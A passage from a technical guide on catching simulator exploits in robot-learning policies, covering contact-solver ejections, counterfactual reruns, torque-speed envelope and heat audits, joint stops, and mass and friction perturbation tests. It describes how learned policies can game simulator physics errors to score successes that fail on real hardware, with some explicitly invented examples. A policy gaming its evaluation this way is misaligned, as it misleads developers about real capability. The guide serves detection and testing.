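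Letting the policy react throughout the episode avoids this problem, but then the choice of setting matters more. With the 1 m/s limit on for whole rollouts, LingBot-VA improved on the can task from 67 to 81 successes out of 90. On Place Object Basket, its success rate fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of the 20 original episodes contained an artifact. HyVLA, a policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, fell from 19 successes in 20 episodes to 10 in 22 on the same task. The limit evidently interferes with something the task needs. It may keep the engine from properly separating the object from its surroundings during ordinary handling, which would fit Unity's warning that a low limit can leave bodies overlapping.

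Changing the timestep partway through an episode is risky. NVIDIA notes that sharply reducing it during a simulation can also make overlapping bodies explode, so a rerun meant to remove an artifact could create one.

### Repairing the cause

Once reruns have led the developer to a specific bug, they can fix it and run the policy again. This is the counterfactual test from the first section. Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX.

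| Policy and tasks | Successes, original engine | Successes, repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 (12 with artifacts) | 98 of 100 (none) |
| HyVLA, same tasks | 90 of 100 (10) | 94 of 100 (1) |
| HyVLA, further episodes of the same tasks | 179 of 200 (30) | 196 of 200 (none) |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

The numbers in parentheses are counts of episodes with an artifact, including successful episodes. The repair helped where the false contacts occurred and made no difference elsewhere, which was not true of the separation limit.

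The repair may also have made the simulator better at predicting hardware results. The team tested five models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials each. HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. The repaired engine produced the same ranking as the robot. But the top four models each succeeded in 20 to 24 of their 30 real trials, so their true order is uncertain.

False contacts can have different causes. In RoboDojo, PhysX reported that a tube was about 10 mm deep in a rack it wasn't touching, but it was running on a graphics processor, where its code doesn't use the threshold. MuJoCo also produced a false contact as a robot put a mug into a microwave, reporting an overlap of 243 mm when its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm.

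### False flags and sticky grippers

The usefulness of the reruns depends on which events the developer chooses to test. Human reviewers found a real artifact in only 26% of the flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Many false flags on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on the table and from fruit that initially overlapped its plate. Simpler rules did worse. When each rule flagged the same share of RoboLab episodes, 20% of the flags for high speed and 13% of the flags for deep overlap were real.

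A false flag wastes a rerun, which is a minor loss. It does more harm if the developer drops every flagged episode from the score without checking, or counts every flagged success as a possible exploit.

The review also found an artifact that SimuGuard had missed, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues wrote the sticking rule described in the previous section to find more such cases. In one episode that the rule caught, a plate rose 10 cm on a single finger, and in another, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table. The original detector had flagged only 45 of the 179 episodes that the rule caught, because a stuck object moves at the speed of the hand.

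A policy could exploit sticking to carry objects without learning to grip them. Only 5 of the 179 episodes succeeded, so there is little sign of that exploit here. The team hasn't found the cause of the sticking, so it doesn't know which setting to change and can't yet test these cases with a controlled rerun.

### Accidents and learned exploits

The artifacts that SimuGuard found were mostly accidents. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 of 59 episodes with an artifact and in 197 of 201 without one. On RoboLab, both policies also succeeded less often in flagged episodes. A policy that had learned to use the ejections would succeed more often in those episodes. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way. On the can task, 16 of 22 failed demonstrations contained an ejection, and 13 of those 16 succeeded when the team limited the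 separation speed.

Suppose instead that a policy has learned an exploit. It has to get a can into a bin beyond the robot's reach, and it presses the can against a thin wall until PhysX throws the can in. It succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes, and 90 of those successes contain a flagged launch. When the can's separation speed is limited around the launch, 85 of the 90 fail, compared with 20 after an irrelevant change. In the repaired engine, the policy succeeds in only 5 of 100 new episodes, whereas LingBot-VA's success rate rose after the repair.

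That example suits the method because each success depends on one large event. A walking robot that gets a small push from the floor four times a second gets 80 in a 20-second episode. A 0.3-second change removes one or two of them, so the robot slows for a moment and the episode still succeeds. To test such a gait, the developer has to correct the error for the whole rollout and let the policy react.

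SimuGuard's detector wouldn't flag the gait because it monitors the objects in a task rather than the robot's body. Even if it did monitor the body, a foot that MuJoCo pushes up at 0.25 m/s would be below its speed threshold. An energy audit of each footfall would be a better way to choose what to rerun.

### Classes caught and missed

| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A more accurate integrator, switched on just before a fast spin, turns success into failure | The energy builds up over the whole episode |
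| Contact-solver error | Limiting the separation speed around a launch turns success into failure | The pushes are small and frequent, or no known setting removes the error |
| Friction error | Correcting the coefficient just before a decisive push makes the robot slip | Nobody suspects the friction, because nothing moves suddenly |
| Impossible actuation | A realistic torque limit, switched on just before a jump, makes it fail | The detector attributes the motion to the robot and discards it |
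| Error in the robot or scene description | Correcting a box's mass just before the lift makes the arm drop it | The wrong mass or shape causes no visible anomaly |
| Missing physics | The engine can model the effect, such as joint friction, but the developer had left it off | The engine has no setting for backlash, heat or damage |

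## Checking torque, speed, power and joint limits

A simulated motor that is stronger than any real one can help a policy in every stride without causing any sudden motion. Developers can catch this by comparing the torques, speeds and angles in a recorded rollout with the limits of the real motors, battery and joints.

### From a command to a torque

A walking policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, like the Go2's mentioned earlier, converts the target into a torque using two gains, one for the distance to the target and one for damping.

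*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the gains to 60 and 1.5 for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. With the joint at rest, the requested torque is 30 N·m for a target 0.5 radians away and 120 N·m for a target 2 radians away. A policy requests a large torque by setting a distant target, which the joint doesn't have to reach.

An ideal simulated actuator delivers the requested torque at once. A real one can't, and each effect that the simulation leaves out can help a policy:

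| Left out | What the simulated robot can then do |
|---|---|
| Torque that falls with speed | Push at full strength with a fast-moving joint |
| Current and battery limits | Push hard with every joint at once |
| Heating | Hold its peak torque indefinitely |
| Delay | Correct a slip several milliseconds too early |
| Gear friction | Swing a leg with less effort |
| Backlash, the play between gear teeth | Reverse a joint without a dead zone |
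| Motor inertia | Stop and reverse a leg too quickly |

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) add that a real motor smooths out rapid torque commands because its current takes time to build up. They write that simulators without this effect often produce policies that are too aggressive or badly timed.

### The operating envelope

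An actuator's operating envelope is the set of combinations of torque and speed that it can deliver. A spinning motor also works as a generator, and the voltage it generates opposes the battery's in proportion to its speed. The remaining voltage drives the current, which produces the torque. In the simplest model, the available torque therefore falls in a straight line:

available torque = standstill torque × (1 − speed / no-load speed)

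At the no-load speed the two voltages cancel and no torque is left. An invented motor with 100 N·m at standstill and a no-load speed of 20 rad/s has these limits:

| Speed | Available torque | Available power | Power with a flat 100 N·m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 75 N·m | 375 W | 500 W |
| 10 rad/s | 50 N·m | 500 W | 1,000 W |
| 15 rad/s | 25 N·m | 375 W | 1,500 W |
| 20 rad/s | 0 | 0 | 2,000 W |

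At 15 rad/s, a simulator with a flat torque limit allows 1,500 W, three times the real motor's peak power. In 50 ms at that speed, the simulated motor does 75 J of work, while the real one could do 19 J. The difference would lift a 15 kg robot by 38 cm. As with the 40 N·m knee earlier, an energy audit misses this exploit because it counts all 75 J as motor work.

Flat limits are common partly because of URDF, a standard file format for describing robots. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, point out that URDF stores one maximum torque and one maximum speed per joint. These limits allow every combination of torque and speed up to those values, including both maximums at once.

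Allowing maximum torque at maximum speed is especially unrealistic if the gear ratio changes as the joint bends. Bjelonic lists such a knee on Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped from ETH Zurich. Depending on the angle, its torque limit ranges from 28 to 315 N·m and its speed limit from 3 to 36 rad/s, with high torque limits at the angles where the speed limits are low. A file that combined the two largest values would allow 11.3 kW. The motor's limits are 35 N·m and 29 rad/s, whose product is 1.0 kW.

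The torque-speed envelope is wider when the motor brakes, because the generated voltage then helps to drive the current. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the sloping limit only to torque in the direction of motion and allows full torque for braking. An audit that also applied the sloping limit to braking would raise a false alarm whenever a fast leg brakes hard.

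The straight line can overestimate the available torque. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that at high speed and load, part of the voltage goes into an effect that produces no torque, so the true limit curves below the line. The motor's iron core also saturates at high currents, after which more current adds less and less torque. The limit also falls as the battery drains. If the voltage drops by 10%, the invented motor can deliver only 15 N·m at 15 rad/s instead of 25.

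### The audit

1. At every physics timestep, log each joint's angle, speed and torque. As in the energy audit, use the torque that the engine applied after clipping.
2. Convert joint values to motor values where the two differ. On Hound, the 45 kg quadruped that Shin and colleagues used, turning the hip also changes the speed of the knee motor.
3. Plot torque against speed for each motor and draw the envelope on the same graph. Points outside it are violations.
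4. Count the violations and record how long each one lasts.
5. At every timestep, add up the power of all joints and compare it with what the battery can supply.
6. Calculate how much each motor heats up.
7. Compare joint angles with the hard stops.
8. Compare how quickly the commands change with the actuator's delay and bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow.

How long a violation lasts helps to separate exploits from noise. A 20-second rollout of 12 joints at a 2 ms timestep has 120,000 torque readings. Suppose 600 of them, or 0.5%, lie outside the envelope. If they are isolated readings spread over all joints, they are probably brief spikes at contact. If they form 30 bursts of 40 ms, all in the hind knees at push-off, the gait may well depend on them.

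To find out, the developer can apply the counterfactual test by clipping the torque to the real envelope and running the policy again.

### Battery and heat

A robot can exceed its battery's power limit even when every motor stays within its own envelope. Twelve of the invented motors at 375 W each need 4.5 kW, which is more than a 3 kW battery can supply. Fey and colleagues capped the total power of a robot arm in simulation because the real arm otherwise went into a protective mode. Miller and colleagues found that the real Spot's knees swung forward too slowly, which they attribute to power distribution limits that their model left out.

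The battery has to supply more power than the motors deliver mechanically. A motor that holds a leg still under load delivers no mechanical power but draws current and heats up. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the Go2's power balance into three parts: the electronics, the heat in the windings and the mechanical power.

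Total power also depends on how braking is counted. If two joints deliver 300 W each while a third brakes at 200 W, the balance for the Go2 gives 400 W of mechanical power, because it subtracts the energy that braking returns to the battery. Fey and colleagues add absolute values and would get 800 W. Adding absolute values is safer when the developer doesn't know how much braking energy the robot recovers.

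Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so average torque understates the heating when torque varies. A motor that delivers 40 N·m for a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise averages 10 N·m, but it heats up as much as one that delivers 20 N·m continuously. If the motor can sustain only 15 N·m, that load is too high even though the average is below the limit. The developer should instead average the squared torque and take the square root.

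Overheating doesn't show up in short rollouts because motors warm up slowly. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 W of heat raises a Go2 motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run. They fitted a heat model to two runs of the manufacturer's walking controller, each over four hours long. The model predicts the temperature at which each motor will settle from a gait's average squared torques and joint speeds. On 12 other runs, some with a second robot and learned gaits, its predictions of the motors' temperatures over time had an average error of about 1 °C. A developer with such a model can estimate a new policy's heating from a few simulated strides.

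The Go2 shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C, so the hottest motor matters more than the total heat. With a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, a policy that Ségas and colleagues trained without regard to heat lasted 19 minutes. A policy they trained to lower the highest predicted temperatures walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out.

Whether overheating reveals an exploit depends on the task. The first policy can complete a ten-minute delivery but not a one-hour patrol, even though a simulation that doesn't model heat would show it succeeding at both. The starting temperature also matters. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), a policy without thermal management overheated in about 70% of trials that began with the motors at 58 °C.

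### Joint stops

A real joint has a hard mechanical stop. Many simulations instead use a soft limit, which pushes back like a stiff spring once the joint has passed it. If the spring has a stiffness of 500 N·m per radian, a motor applying 40 N·m holds the joint 0.08 radians, or 4.6°, beyond the limit. At the shoulder of a 0.7 m arm, this adds almost 6 cm to the hand's range of movement. A policy could use that extra range to press a button that the real arm can't reach.

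A soft limit can also act as a spring. The leg and rotor from the energy audit have a combined inertia of 0.03 kg·m². If they reach the stop at 10 rad/s, they overrun it by 4.4° and, without damping, swing back at full speed 24 ms later with no work from the motor. On hardware, the same motion would slam the joint into its stop in every stride. The audit should therefore record how far each joint overruns its stop and how fast it is moving when it gets there.

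Some robots have software that protects their joint stops. When the target angle lies beyond a stop, Bjelonic's controller removes a growing share of the excess as the joint moves through a band just before the stop. For example, with a stop at 2.2 radians and a band that starts at 2.0, a joint at 2.1 is halfway through, so a target of 2.6 becomes 2.4. At the stop, the controller removes all of the excess, so it no longer pushes the joint toward the stop. A leg that is already moving fast can still hit it. The same code runs in simulation and on the robot, so the developer can count how often a policy relies on it.

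### Delay and bandwidth

A policy that issues 50 commands a second can make a joint's torque alternate up to 25 times a second. In Bjelonic's tests, one of Tytan's hip motors followed torque commands almost perfectly at that frequency, and at 50 Hz its torque was only about 11% too weak. Delay is a bigger concern for this motor. Bjelonic's fits gave a delay of 7.5 ms for both Tytan and ANYmal, another quadruped. This is less than 2% of a cycle for a leg that swings twice a second, but almost a fifth of a cycle for a foot that vibrates at 25 Hz. A vibration that pushes off at the right moment in simulation would push too late on the robot.

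The developer can check for this by calculating which frequencies make up the logged torque. If much of the torque lies above a few hertz, the developer should rerun the policy with the measured delay added to the simulation. Miller and colleagues, for example, timed messages to Spot's motors and added a 5 ms delay to their simulation.

### What happened when developers left the limits out

Shin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that these limits matter. They trained one policy for Hound with the torque-speed envelope and one without it. In simulation, both ran at 6.5 m/s. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the envelope also reached 6.5 m/s, but the one trained without it reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. A run counted as a success if the robot kept its speed for 10 seconds.

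An audit would have predicted the problem. When Shin and colleagues reran the second policy with the envelope switched on in simulation, its reward didn't change below 3 m/s, where it had never needed torque the motors couldn't produce. The reward began to drop at about 4 m/s, close to the speed at which the real robot began to fail. The first policy showed that Hound's motors were strong enough for 6.5 m/s, but the second had learned a way of running that they couldn't produce. The evidence comes from only one robot and apparently one policy of each kind, but few other experiments test the same omission both in simulation and on hardware.

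Tao and colleagues compared three motor models on BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped. They trained a policy with each model in IsaacGym and measured its top speed in MuJoCo under realistic limits:

| Motor limits during training | Top speed |
|---|---|
| Flat | 11.0 m/s |
| Simplified, without the voltage loss at high speed | 11.7 m/s |
| Full model | 12.4 m/s |

The more realistic the limits were in training, the faster the robot ran in the test. Tao and colleagues conclude that policies exploit torque that the motors can't deliver, then lose power and pitch back and forth when the limits apply. They report real-robot speeds only for the full model, which reached 11.65 m/s outdoors and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, so the comparison doesn't show how far the other two policies would have fallen short on hardware.

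### Measuring a robot's actuators

The audit depends on accurate figures for the actuators, and some actuator effects are hard to calculate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the calculation with an actuator network, a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its present and recent speeds and distances from the target position. They trained it on less than four minutes of data from the robot ANYmal, whose joints contain springs and can measure torque.

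| Torque prediction | Average error, data like the training data | Average error, data from walking policies |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator network | 0.74 N·m | 0.97 N·m |
| Ideal actuator | 3.55 N·m | 5.74 N·m |

Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot, but those trained with ideal actuators shook violently and fell before completing a step. So did those trained with a hand-built model that the team had tuned for more than a week. The team suspects neither model represented the delays properly. The failures were probably not exploits under the retraining test, because training with realistic actuators produced a policy that walked well.

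As part of the audit, a developer can also feed the logged motion to an actuator network and compare its torques with the simulator's. The network's error was larger on data from walking policies than on data similar to its training data. It may be larger still for an exploit, whose motion could be unlike anything the network was trained on.

Most robots can't measure joint torque, so later work has looked for methods that don't need those measurements. Bjelonic's method fits each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot, by comparing a hanging robot's swinging legs with a simulation. For one of Tytan's hips, it gave a motor inertia of 0.106 kg·m², about four times the 0.025 kg·m² that tests of a single motor suggested. A developer who trusted the single-motor tests would have simulated a leg that was too easy to accelerate. The method doesn't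 fit torque or speed limits, so the developer needs another source for those.

Miller and colleagues estimated torque limits for Spot's knees. They ran a policy on the robot and searched for the simulated limits and joint friction that best reproduced the overall distribution of joint angles, speeds and commands. The fitted knee can deliver up to 97 N·m at low speed. This limit starts to fall at 9.5 rad/s and reaches zero at 25 rad/s. A policy retrained with these values ran at 5.2 m/s, compared with 3.7 m/s for the original policy. Friction and torque limits changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase. The method also requires running a policy on the robot, so its limits come too late for an audit before the first hardware trial, unless a cautious policy or the manufacturer's controller can supply the data.

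Fey and colleagues worked with an arm whose gears have complicated friction and lag, which makes motor current a poor guide to torque. They trained a network to add corrective torques until the simulated arm moved like the real one. They then trained ball-throwing policies in six versions of the simulator and tried them on the arm. The policy from the corrected simulator threw farthest, with the smallest difference between simulation and reality. The policy from the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball. Randomizing friction, inertia and gains during training produced a policy that was unstable on the real arm.

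### Limits during training or afterward

Morgenstein and colleagues object that strict limits can keep a policy from learning, especially on large humanoids. If a robot grows by a factor c in every dimension, the stiffness gain it needs to hold itself up grows by a factor of about c⁴, but its motor torque grows by only about c³. Suppose a small robot has a gain of 100 N·m per radian and a torque limit of 100 N·m, so that a target one radian away uses all its torque. A robot twice as large needs a gain of 1,600 N·m per radian but has only 800 N·m of torque, so it reaches its limit at half a radian. Early in training, a policy tries random target angles. On the larger robot, most of these produce the same maximum torque, so the policy learns little from trying different ones.

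Limits on heat can also reduce performance. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a policy that learned to avoid overheating walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs.

A developer can avoid these problems by training without limits and enforcing them at the audit, but the results from Hound show that the policy may then fail the audit and need retraining. On Hound and BlackPanther2, training with realistic limits produced faster robots, so the objection to training with limits doesn't seem to hold for quadrupeds of that size. It may hold for large humanoids, but Morgenstein and colleagues report no experiment comparing training with and without limits.

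One compromise is to add the limits later in training. Ségas and colleagues switched on their heat penalty after 5,000 rounds of training, once the policy could cross difficult terrain. Morgenstein and colleagues' method has a similar effect because the second policy learns the first one's gait in a realistic model of the robot.

A policy trained under the limits still needs an audit, but the audit is less informative. If the simulator clips every torque to an envelope, an audit with the same envelope can only confirm that the clipping works. It is more useful to log how often the policy requests torque beyond the limit. In Hound's training, such requests became rarer when the envelope was on, because exceeding it gained the policy nothing, while the abrupt commands needed to do so still incurred a penalty. A finished policy that makes many such requests is operating at the edge of the envelope,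 and a small error in the envelope could make it fail.

### What a compliant rollout can hide

A wrong data sheet can hide an exploit. If it lists the invented motor's no-load speed as 24 rad/s instead of 20, the audit allows 37.5 N·m at 15 rad/s, which is 50% too much. Measuring one motor on a test bench would reveal the error.

The limits can also change with wear. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies on ANYmal for more than three months without retraining, even after replacing one drive with one whose spring was three times stiffer. This suggests that a robust policy can tolerate some change. But a policy that uses all the available torque has no margin for a worn gearbox or an old battery.

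A policy can stay within the motor limits and still damage other parts of the robot. In Fey and colleagues' experiments, two links of the arm failed and a third bent slightly because fast movements put more stress on the links than their material could take, and the team had to reinforce the arm. An audit would need a separate limit on the load in each link.

Some effects don't appear as a limit. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), humanoid policies trained with ordinary domain randomization were already slow in MuJoCo, averaging 0.42 m/s, about half the commanded speed. When the researchers added joint stiffness that the policies had not encountered in training, two of the three policies collapsed and the third stood still. A list of maximum torques and speeds would not have predicted the collapse.

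Finally, a torque within its limit can act through an impossible contact. A gripper that lifts a mug by the invisible block in its handle may need only 2 N·m from each finger. A wrong mass can also make the simulated torque too low. Holding the mislabeled 2 kg box half a meter from the shoulder takes 9.8 N·m for the box alone, but the logged torque is only 1 N·m.

### Classes caught and missed

| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
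|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A limb gains energy until its joint turns faster than the motor can | The joint stays below its speed limit |
| Contact-solver error | A push from the floor drives a joint past its stop | The floor throws the foot upward while every joint stays within its limits |
| Friction error | Almost never | The feet grip too well at normal torques |
| Impossible actuation | The applied torque lies outside the real motor's envelope | The audit and the simulator use the same wrong data sheet |
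| Error in the robot or scene description | The file gives a joint too much torque or range, and the developer has measured the real values | A wrong mass or collision shape makes the task easier at normal torques |
| Missing physics | The logged torques would overheat a motor or overload the battery | The model leaves out backlash, flexing or links that can break |

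## Changing mass, friction and other physical parameters

A torque audit relies on measured limits, and every measurement has some error. If a scale gives a robot's mass as 15.0 kg, the true mass may be 14.9 or 15.1 kg, so a policy meant for the real robot has to work at those masses too. In a perturbation test, the developer varies a physical quantity within its measurement uncertainty, reruns the policy in closed loop at each value and plots the success rates as a robustness curve. The test flags the policy if the success rate anywhere in the range falls below a preset threshold, such as half the rate in the unchanged simulator.

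A perturbation test doesn't change the policy, whereas domain randomization varies similar quantities during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation. The developer also keeps the timestep and solver settings fixed during the test. A real gripper has a mass and a friction coefficient, but the number of solver iterations has no physical counterpart, so no measurement could give a realistic range for it.

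### Why a small change can expose an exploit

Some exploits depend on a coincidence that a tiny change would remove. Suppose a robot has to throw a ball over a 2 cm board into a bin, but the policy throws it straight at the board at 10 m/s, so the ball moves 5 cm in each 5 ms timestep, as in the earlier tunneling example. If the board stands 102 to 104 cm from the release point, the engine places the ball at 100 cm and then at 105 cm, on either side of the board.

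A heavier ball flies more slowly if the arm gives it the same energy. Treating the ball as a point that moves in a straight line gives these results:

| Ball's mass | Speed | Positions nearest the board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10.00 m/s | 100.0 and 105.0 cm | Passes through |
| 1% heavier | 9.95 m/s | 99.5 and 104.5 cm | Passes through |
| 3% heavier | 9.85 m/s | 98.5 and 103.5 cm | Hits the board |
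| 5% heavier | 9.76 m/s | 97.6 and 102.5 cm | Hits the board |
| 8% heavier | 9.62 m/s | 101.0 and 105.8 cm | Passes through |

With the 3% heavier ball, a proper throw over the board would land about 3% short, which hardly matters for a bin one meter away. The exploit goes from certain success to certain failure and back again. Both the drop and the recovery are suspicious because a real throw would not change so abruptly.

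The same exploit can also look robust to changes in mass. If the release point varies by several centimeters between rollouts, the ball skips the board in about 60% of throws at every mass, so the curve is flat.

### Fragile skills and robust exploits

A legitimate skill that needs precision can fail much more often after a small change in physical parameters. *APEX* (2026) tested peg insertion in simulation while increasing the dry friction in the arm's joints. When the arm replayed recorded motions directly, success fell from 20% to 7%. The average tracking error rose by only about 6 milliradians, from 20.6 to 26.4, but an extra 6 milliradians at the shoulder of a 0.7 m arm moves the hand by about 4 mm, which is enough to miss a hole. The added error can therefore explain the drop without an exploit. With a method that adapts the motion during execution, success stayed between 80% and 87%.

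A developer who gets an alarm can make the same comparison with a trusted controller. If that controller also fails, the task is probably sensitive to the physical parameters. If it succeeds, the policy is at fault, though it may be imprecise rather than exploiting the simulator's physics.

Conversely, an exploit can work at every parameter setting if the simulator error it uses is present at all of them. A simulated motor without a speed limit lets a robot run impossibly fast whether the robot weighs 14 or 16 kg. The ejections that Zhou and colleagues studied were nearly as frequent with a can ten times heavier, so a policy that used them to throw objects would pass a test that varied the can's mass.

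A drop in success is easier to interpret when you know whether the change made the task easier or harder. In *PiHand* (2026), higher friction made grasping easier for all three methods tested. At four times the normal object mass, the methods lost 11.7%, 52.8% and 67.2% of their success rates. Heavier objects are harder to hold, so these losses don't point to an exploit. A grasp that failed with a slightly lighter object or slightly more friction would be much harder to explain.

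### Setting the ranges

These are simple ways to measure the main quantities, with invented results for a 15 kg robot:

| Quantity | Measurement | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Weigh the robot | 14.9 to 15.1 kg |
| Center of mass | Stand the robot on two scales and compare the readings | 5 mm either way |
| Friction | Tilt the surface until a block slides, at 30° to 32°, and take the tangent | 0.58 to 0.62 |
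| Restitution (rebound speed divided by impact speed) | Drop an object from 1 m, see it rebound 3 to 5 cm, and take the square root of the height ratio | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Delay | Time many commands until the motor responds | 5 to 8 ms |
| Sensor offset | Move a joint to a known angle and compare the reading | 0.01 radians either way |

The developer should center the tested range on the measured value rather than the simulator's. The 37° gait from the first section needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.75. It passes if the simulator uses 0.8 and the developer tests 0.75 to 0.85, but if the developer measures the laboratory floor at 0.6 and tests 0.55 to 0.65, it fails at every value. If the robot will walk on several floors, the range has to cover all of them.

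Contact parameters are harder to estimate because the value that fits best in a physics engine may differ from the measured one, as it did for the cube that Acosta and colleagues tossed. Varying the friction coefficient from 0.16 to 0.20, around the cube's measured value, would have missed the best fit in all three engines. For the jumping robot Cassie, a wide range of contact parameters reproduced the landings about equally well, so those data couldn't narrow the range much. In such cases the developer has to test the whole range that fits the data.

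Changing a mass usually means changing the moment of inertia too. If a box becomes 5% heavier throughout, its inertia also rises by 5%. Leaving the inertia unchanged would model a box with all the extra mass concentrated at its center.

### One parameter at a time, then several

Varying one parameter at a time shows which ones matter. With six parameters and five values each, including the original, this takes 25 settings. Testing every combination would take 5⁶, or 15,625.

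Single changes can miss interactions. Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, trained a policy in MuJoCo to swing up a pendulum and balance it on a tilting board. They varied the motor delay and the board's motion, with 500 episodes per setting:

| Board | 5 ms delay | 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Tilting on both axes, up to 30°/s | 95.8% | 85.6% |
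| Tilting on both axes, up to 45°/s | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| Tilting on both axes, up to 60°/s | 85.8% | 71.8% |

The longer delay alone lowers performance by 1.2 percentage points, and the fastest tilting alone lowers it by 12.8. Together they lower it by 26.8 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. A developer who tested the delay only on a still board would have concluded that it has little effect.

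When there are too many combinations to test, Latin hypercube sampling spreads a limited number of runs evenly. For 1,000 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 1,000 slices and uses every slice once, in random combinations. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used this method to test scripted pick-and-place controllers on two robot arms, with 10,000 runs per arm. Another 10,000 runs on one arm concentrated on parameter values where it succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. All 30,000 runs took under 14 hours on one computer.

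Kim then fitted a formula for the friction coefficient at which a run is equally likely to succeed or fail, for an object of mass m in kilograms:

critical friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. This increase makes physical sense because heavier objects need more grip. If the boundary decreased with mass, that would be a reason to look for an exploit. The formula is only a rough guide, since the risk model behind it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 78% of the time. The additional runs raised that figure only slightly, from 75.4%. Kim also chose the region for those runs by looking at each parameter separately, which could miss failures that depend on a particular combination of parameters.

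### Enough rollouts

With 100 rollouts at each setting, a fall in success rate from 98% to 90% is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for one comparison, but a developer who tests 50 settings has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one such fall by luck. With 500 rollouts per setting, the same fall is 5.4 standard errors.

The usual error bars are also unreliable for success rates near 100%. For 98 successes in 100 trials, they run from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. Truong and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which stay below 100% and would give 93.0% to 99.4% here. Using the same starting states at every setting reduces noise, because an unusually hard start then affects every point on the curve.

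### Random sampling and worst-case search

Random sampling estimates how often a policy fails across the parameter range, but it can easily miss a small region of failures. If a policy fails only when each of six parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range, random sampling finds a failure once in a million settings on average. A search program instead starts from settings where the policy does slightly worse and varies them to reduce its performance further.

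*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared random pushes with pushes chosen by a policy trained to make a simulated walking robot fall. Both were limited to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four kinds of random push test caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained policy made the robot fall every time. The paper also reports that 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to make the robot fall, and only three succeeded.

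They then attacked a much more robust controller that had helped win a DARPA competition for underground robots. The attacker could change the speed commands, add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. Any two of these together made the robot fall, though no single one did.

Shi and colleagues could also apply the commands and orientation errors to a real robot, which let them check part of the result. In both simulation and reality, the robot stayed up with errors limited to 2° but lost its balance at 3°. The real robot's orientation estimates were already off by almost 3° at times on a flat indoor floor.

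A failure found by a search is still weak evidence of an exploit. The competition controller had walked through real caves, and it fell only when the disturbance changed at every control step in response to its movements. A wrong mass or friction coefficient stays constant during a rollout, so the search should also hold these values constant during each rollout.

The developer should also rerun the worst setting with new rollouts, because the worst result among many settings is partly due to chance and makes the policy look worse in that setting than it is. Choosing the best of many saved policies causes the same kind of error in the other direction.

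### Why the training score is too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a policy's training score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose the true parameters are unknown, and training uses a random sample of the possible simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

average of the best score on a sample − best average score over all possible simulators

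This difference can't be negative. On any sample of simulators, the best policy for that sample scores at least as well as the policy with the best average over all possible simulators. Averaged over many samples, the first term is therefore at least as large as the second.

Suppose each of ten gaits succeeds 90% of the time at half of the possible friction coefficients and 70% at the other half, independently of the other gaits. Every gait averages 80%. If training uses only one coefficient, the best gait there will almost certainly score 90%, but its expected score on a real floor with an unknown coefficient is 80%. More rollouts at the same coefficient would still give about 90%. Averaging over 25 coefficients lowers the best gait's training score to about 83%, which is closer to the 80% expected on a real floor.

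Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks or stays the same as the sample gets larger. They also use this idea to decide when to stop training. Their method trains rival policies in other random simulators and compares the candidate with them in those simulators. If the rivals do much better, the candidate has fitted its own simulators too closely, and training starts again with a larger sample.

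The proof assumes that the real robot resembles one of the possible simulators. If every simulator models the motor without a speed limit, the training score can be far too high even with an infinite sample. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* that a more accurate simulator can produce better controllers, but that a policy trained for a single simulator tends to transfer less well.

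### Testing a policy trained with randomization

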